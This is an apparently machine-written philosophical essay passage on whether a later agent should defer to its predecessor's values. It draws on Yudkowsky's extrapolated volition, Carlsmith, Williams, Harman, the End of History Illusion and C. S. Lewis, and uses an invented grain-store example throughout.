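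He tested this with an extreme case in which al-Qaeda programmers can build such a machine and are honestly afraid of getting it wrong. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist enemy in the same position, who would certainly ignore an instruction to follow the Qur'an. The only advice he might take is the general advice not to trust his present self and to try to find out what he would want if he knew more. The programmers would then have reason to follow it themselves. The two owners of the grain store could give each other this advice, since neither has to accept the other's ranking first. Following it would mean not freezing either the ancestor's equal concern or the present self's narrow concern.

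An ancestor gets no final say under this proposal. Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. He expected a good future to shock present people too. Even so, he didn't rule out appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the machine. He also thought, at first, that the machine should heed a warning from people's distant future selves more readily than an instruction that present people couldn't understand. If those future selves valued cheesecake for incomprehensible reasons, that might justify protecting cheesecakes, but hardly filling everyone's life with them.

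Extrapolation is easy to accept when the wiser self knows just one more fact, but harder when the change takes years of education. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a large random pattern in a grid simulation could die out completely. Education might turn the hunter into the scientist, but it would be odd to tell the hunter that he had wanted to solve the puzzle all along. His education would have replaced his old wants with a new one, without satisfying the old ones or showing them to be mistaken.

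Yudkowsky saw that starting from different reasonable definitions of people's volition might lead to different outcomes, each best by its own criterion. He was willing to accept any that gave people a good place to live. That may be a sensible attitude for an engineer, but it is less useful to the owner of the grain store, who wants to know whether Keep is a mistake, if it is one under some outcomes and not under others.

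### Choosing between idealised selves

In 2021, Carlsmith examined this difficulty in the view that something is valuable for an agent *because* an idealised version of that agent would value it. If there were independent moral truths, we could prefer the method of idealising that was best at finding them, just as we prefer the clock that tells the right time. On this view there are no such truths. The method determines the answer, so we can't use the answer to check the method.

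Carlsmith imagines a future version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors. This future self can't explain the appeal, though he says it is a bit like happiness. Asked whether the patterns are conscious, he says the closest short answer is no. He warns Carlsmith that making happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously severe mistake. He may be right, or his values may have become alien to Carlsmith even though the two share a childhood.

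A more ordinary case is a novel that turns its readers into egoists without making false statements or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too, and that he would then believe his new values were the correct ones. If being fully informed includes undergoing the effects of every book, his idealised self is an egoist. If it doesn't, somebody has decided to exclude this book as brainwashing, and the altruist and the egoist would disagree about whether to do so.

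The grain store shows how the order of learning could matter. In these invented cases, the owner takes in the same facts each time.

| How the owner reflects | What it ends up valuing | Would it then approve of the method? |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the next valley for a year, then studies the old wars | Everyone equally | Yes |
| Studies the old wars, then lives in the next valley for a year | Its own people first | Yes |
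| Takes in everything at once, with a greatly enlarged mind | Something neither self can understand | Yes |

We can't use the last column to choose between the methods, because an agent that has just acquired some values will usually be glad of whatever led to them. Carlsmith considers choosing the method according to the agent's present attitudes. But the agent may be torn between the first two methods, and its present preference for one would then be beyond criticism. Some people would also choose a way of reflecting that shut out unwelcome facts. Appealing to what they would choose if they were better informed is circular, because the idealised self would then be choosing the method that defines it. Carlsmith compares this to telling people who disagree about the best voting system to vote on it using the best system.

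Sometimes the choice of method won't matter. Carlsmith doubts that many of his plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks, so he can call these mistakes without deciding which self has authority. If every reasonable method of reflection led the owner to reject burning surplus grain while its neighbours starved, burning it would be a mistake in the same sense. Keep might also be a mistake, but the methods in the table give different results for it.

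One reader warned that hoping for agreement is risky. Someone with no settled values has little to lose by following reflection wherever it leads, but someone with firm convictions may give up something worth fighting for in exchange for the fairly arbitrary result of one procedure. For example, an agent with an unshakeable love for its own people has more to fear from an open-ended inquiry than one that favours them only out of habit.

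Carlsmith concludes that people have to choose which of their possible selves to listen to, and that this choice partly makes them who they are. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, Carlsmith thought the friend could refuse to obey it. Carlsmith suggests treating imagined selves as advisers, and there is no obvious reason why an ancestor couldn't be one of them. He also tentatively called the final choice infallible, which another reader found odd. The reader argued that nobody calls a taste in food infallible, because "correct" doesn't mean anything at that level. If the reader is right, the agent and its ancestor may reach a point where they still differ but neither has a mistake left to find.

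### Moral progress as evidence

Wei Dai's appeal to "normativity" didn't explain how a person could know that his values were wrong. History might supply some evidence even if reflection doesn't, because so many earlier people were sincerely wrong about slavery, torture and conquest. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, uses this record to argue that Western societies, too, are probably doing something terrible without realising it. The Romans were proud of having given up human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right.

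His other argument needs no history. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that each of 15 practices, such as eating meat or imprisoning so many people, is not a moral catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them is a catastrophe is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so it is more likely than not that at least one is. Williams thinks this is conservative, partly because some of the possible errors exclude each other. A society can't punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 excluded each other, the chance of a catastrophe would be 15 × 5 = 75 per cent. But errors can also go together. If the same underlying mistake would make every one of the practices wrong, and nothing else would, the chance could be as low as 5 per cent.

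These arguments assume that there are moral facts to be wrong about, as Williams says. They also don't support adopting the ancestor's preferences. The ancestor's values belong to the same record of error that makes the present ones doubtful, and knowing that some unidentified practice is wrong is no reason to restore any particular old one. Williams recommends treating moral inquiry as urgent and keeping enough resources and flexibility to change course when an error is found. For the owner of the grain store, that might mean leaving some grain unassigned and refusing to make any values permanent, whether its own or the ancestor's.

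In a discussion of *the possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a blog post that restates Williams's case, a commenter objected that no system can properly evaluate itself from inside. People a century from now may see catastrophes in 2025, the commenter argued, but theirs won't be the one true viewpoint either. The post suggests that people can still recognize some of their moral errors from inside. Its author believes in an ongoing catastrophe mainly because he can already point to one, the treatment of animals on factory farms, and he condemns it on the basis of a dislike of cruelty that most people who eat the meat already share.

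Holden Karnofsky, a writer and philanthropist, asked in 2022 how people could make ethical decisions that would still look good after much more moral progress. He distrusted ordinary intuitions because people had once found lynchings intuitively acceptable. His candidate for a "future-proof" ethics was to apply a few principles systematically, aim for the greatest good for the greatest number, and give moral weight to anything that can feel pleasure or pain.

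Several readers thought Karnofsky had assumed what he needed to show. A devout Christian from several centuries ago would see the present as a decline. Morality seems to improve toward our own time because we measure it by how close it is to ours, and people who expect to find future morality repugnant could use the same method to reject it. One reader replaced Karnofsky's principle that ethics should centre on others with one that it should centre on God, and asked why the first was more future-proof. The same reader, who thinks Catholic ethics is mistaken, pointed out that Roman Catholicism also applies its principles systematically, even when they offend modern intuitions.

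A defender answered that later generations know more. They no longer believe in witches, and they have seen how Nazism turned out. This is a good reason to prefer later views where the earlier ones depended on ignorance, and it gives a present self some advantage over its ancestor. But it doesn't apply to the two owners in the original example, who have the same facts. A lineage can also lose knowledge, as a nation can.

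People who favour Karnofsky's approach often mention that early utilitarians supported reforms, such as equal rights for women, long before most of their contemporaries did. A reader brought up James Fitzjames Stephen, a utilitarian judge who attacked John Stuart Mill's case for women's rights. Perhaps we remember mainly the utilitarians whose causes won. To show that their method was reliable, someone would have to count everyone who used it.

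In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a similar complaint about the "expanding circle", the idea that people have steadily extended moral concern to more beings. He argues that it counts every group that has gained concern and ignores those that have lost it. Ancient people gave gods and sacred places an enormous share of their moral attention, and they honoured the dead, whose graves modern people neglect. Suppose a society has begun to care about four kinds of being and stopped caring about three. Someone who thinks the three never deserved concern will count four gains, while someone who thinks they did will count a net gain of only one.

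Some of the exclusions follow from changed beliefs. People who stop making offerings to a god because they no longer think he exists haven't become less kind, just as people who stopped executing witches because they no longer believed in witchcraft needn't have become more merciful. The dead are harder to classify, because everyone agrees they existed. We may neglect their wishes because we believe nothing can affect them now, or because we have stopped caring what they wanted. An ancestor who expected its descendants to honour its wishes would see this neglect as one of the great moral losses of modern history, while many of its descendants would call it progress and cite the expanding circle.

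### Why being glad of a change doesn't justify it

Agents who look back on their lineage will usually find that its history led to things they love. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman examines the familiar reasoning that you should do something because you will later be glad you did. For example, you might decide to stay in and work instead of going out to a film because tomorrow you will be glad you worked. This reasoning is often sensible, but Harman shows that it can go wrong when the decision itself changes what you will care about.

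A teenage girl may know that if she has a baby now, she will love it and be glad she had it. It doesn't follow that she should have a baby now, when she could give a child a much better start by waiting. Harman also discusses parents deciding whether to cure their baby's deafness. If they don't, they will come to love the person their deaf child grows into, and may reasonably prefer not to have cured the deafness. That preference can still be no guide to what they should have done, because it depends on an attachment that formed only after they chose, as a result of the choice.

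R. Jay Wallace goes further in *The View from Here* (2013). He argues that loving someone unconditionally commits us to affirming whatever had to happen for that person to exist. The girl who had the baby may therefore be unable to regret her decision, all things considered, even though she can see that it was wrong. Wallace thinks many comfortable people are in a similar position. They can't sincerely wish their own lives had never happened, even though the projects that give those lives meaning depend on social inequalities that nobody should welcome.

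If Wallace is right, the owner could say that the narrowing of its concern was a mistake and also be glad that it happened. But its case differs from the mother's, because her child would not exist if she had decided otherwise, whereas the owner's people would still exist if it had gone on caring about outsiders or came to care about them again. Its love for its people gives it a reason to be glad that it settled among them, but much less reason to be glad that it lost other concerns while it lived there.

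People also tend to think they have finished changing. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In one study, about 7,500 adults described their personalities. Half of them, chosen at random, then described themselves as they had been ten years earlier, and the other half predicted how they would be in ten years. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. The researchers found the same pattern for basic values, such as security and success.

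A smaller study measured the mistake in dollars. People said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier the following week.

The gap need not mean that people underestimate future change, because they might exaggerate how much they have already changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against a survey that had measured the same people's personalities about ten years apart, but the check did not cover values. A single prediction can also hide the change a person expects. Suppose a woman rates the importance of security at 5 and thinks that in ten years her rating is equally likely to be 3 or 7. Her best single prediction is 5, so she seems to expect no change, though she is certain her rating will change by 2. In *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History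 Illusion* (2022), Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found a larger gap between past and predicted change among Americans than among Japanese people. The extent to which people think they have finished changing may therefore depend partly on culture.

Even if the illusion is real, it concerns how much people will change, not whether they will improve. It is a good reason to hesitate before freezing one's values just because they seem settled. The same caution applies to the ancestor, which probably expected to keep caring about everyone.

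### Lewis's law above every generation

C. S. Lewis thought the contest between earlier and later values depended on a mistake. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that there is an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, and that cultures everywhere had recognised it in broadly similar forms. A father who believes courage is good and teaches his son to be brave passes on something that binds them both. Another father might teach courage only because brave sons are useful. Lewis compared the first to an old bird teaching a young one to fly, and the second to a poultry-keeper.

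Lewis feared that science would one day let a single generation choose the values of everyone after it. These "conditioners" would no longer believe in the Tao, so they would have only their own impulses to guide them. They couldn't rely on their sense of duty, because they would also have to decide whether people should keep having one. An ancestor that deliberately gave its successor a narrow concern would be a conditioner on a small scale.

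For Lewis, coming first gives an ancestor no authority. It and its successor answer to the same moral law, so the successor should reject the ancestor's values if they violate that law. But he gave tradition a large role, because he thought that people recognise moral reasons only if their upbringing has trained their feelings properly, and that sound reform has to come from within the traditional morality. This is more favourable to an ancestor than anything in Rawls or Yudkowsky. A successor with badly trained feelings could reflect indefinitely without seeing what was wrong, so it would do better to trust a well-brought-up predecessor.

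Carlsmith objects that Lewis mostly tries to frighten his readers into believing in the Tao. Even if we would all be tyrants or slaves without the Tao, that wouldn't show that it exists. Carlsmith also denies that we would be. He imagines choosing whether to create Alice, who wants only paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy. If you create Bob because you want more joy in the world, you settle in advance what he will choose, but he still chooses it freely and for his own reasons, so you haven't enslaved him. By the same reasoning, the present self's values can be fully its own even if an ancestor picked them. Rewriting Alice's mind while she slept would be different, because she already has values and doesn't want to lose them.

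Carlsmith would object to forcing values into someone's head even if those values were the true ones. People can believe in objective morality without approving of forcing it on others. Someone who thought the ancestor had been right about outsiders would therefore need a further argument to justify forcing its values on an unwilling successor, although the successor could choose to readopt them.

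Carlsmith answers the puzzle about duty by denying that people have to stand outside their values to judge them. People who could make themselves love cruelty can ask whether they should, and answer that they shouldn't, because it would lead to more cruelty and they don't want that. He is right that this answer isn't confused, but each owner of the grain store would give the same kind of answer when refusing the other's values. Carlsmith's reply shows how an agent can go on valuing things without the Tao, but an owner can't use it to work out which of these refusals was the mistake.

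If the Tao exists, one of these sets of values is mistaken. Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously and wants people to remain able to notice it. But the agent would still have to work out which of its predecessors had been well brought up. If its own feelings are badly trained, it may pick the wrong one. If they are sound enough to pick the right one, it can probably see for itself what is owed to the people in the next valley.
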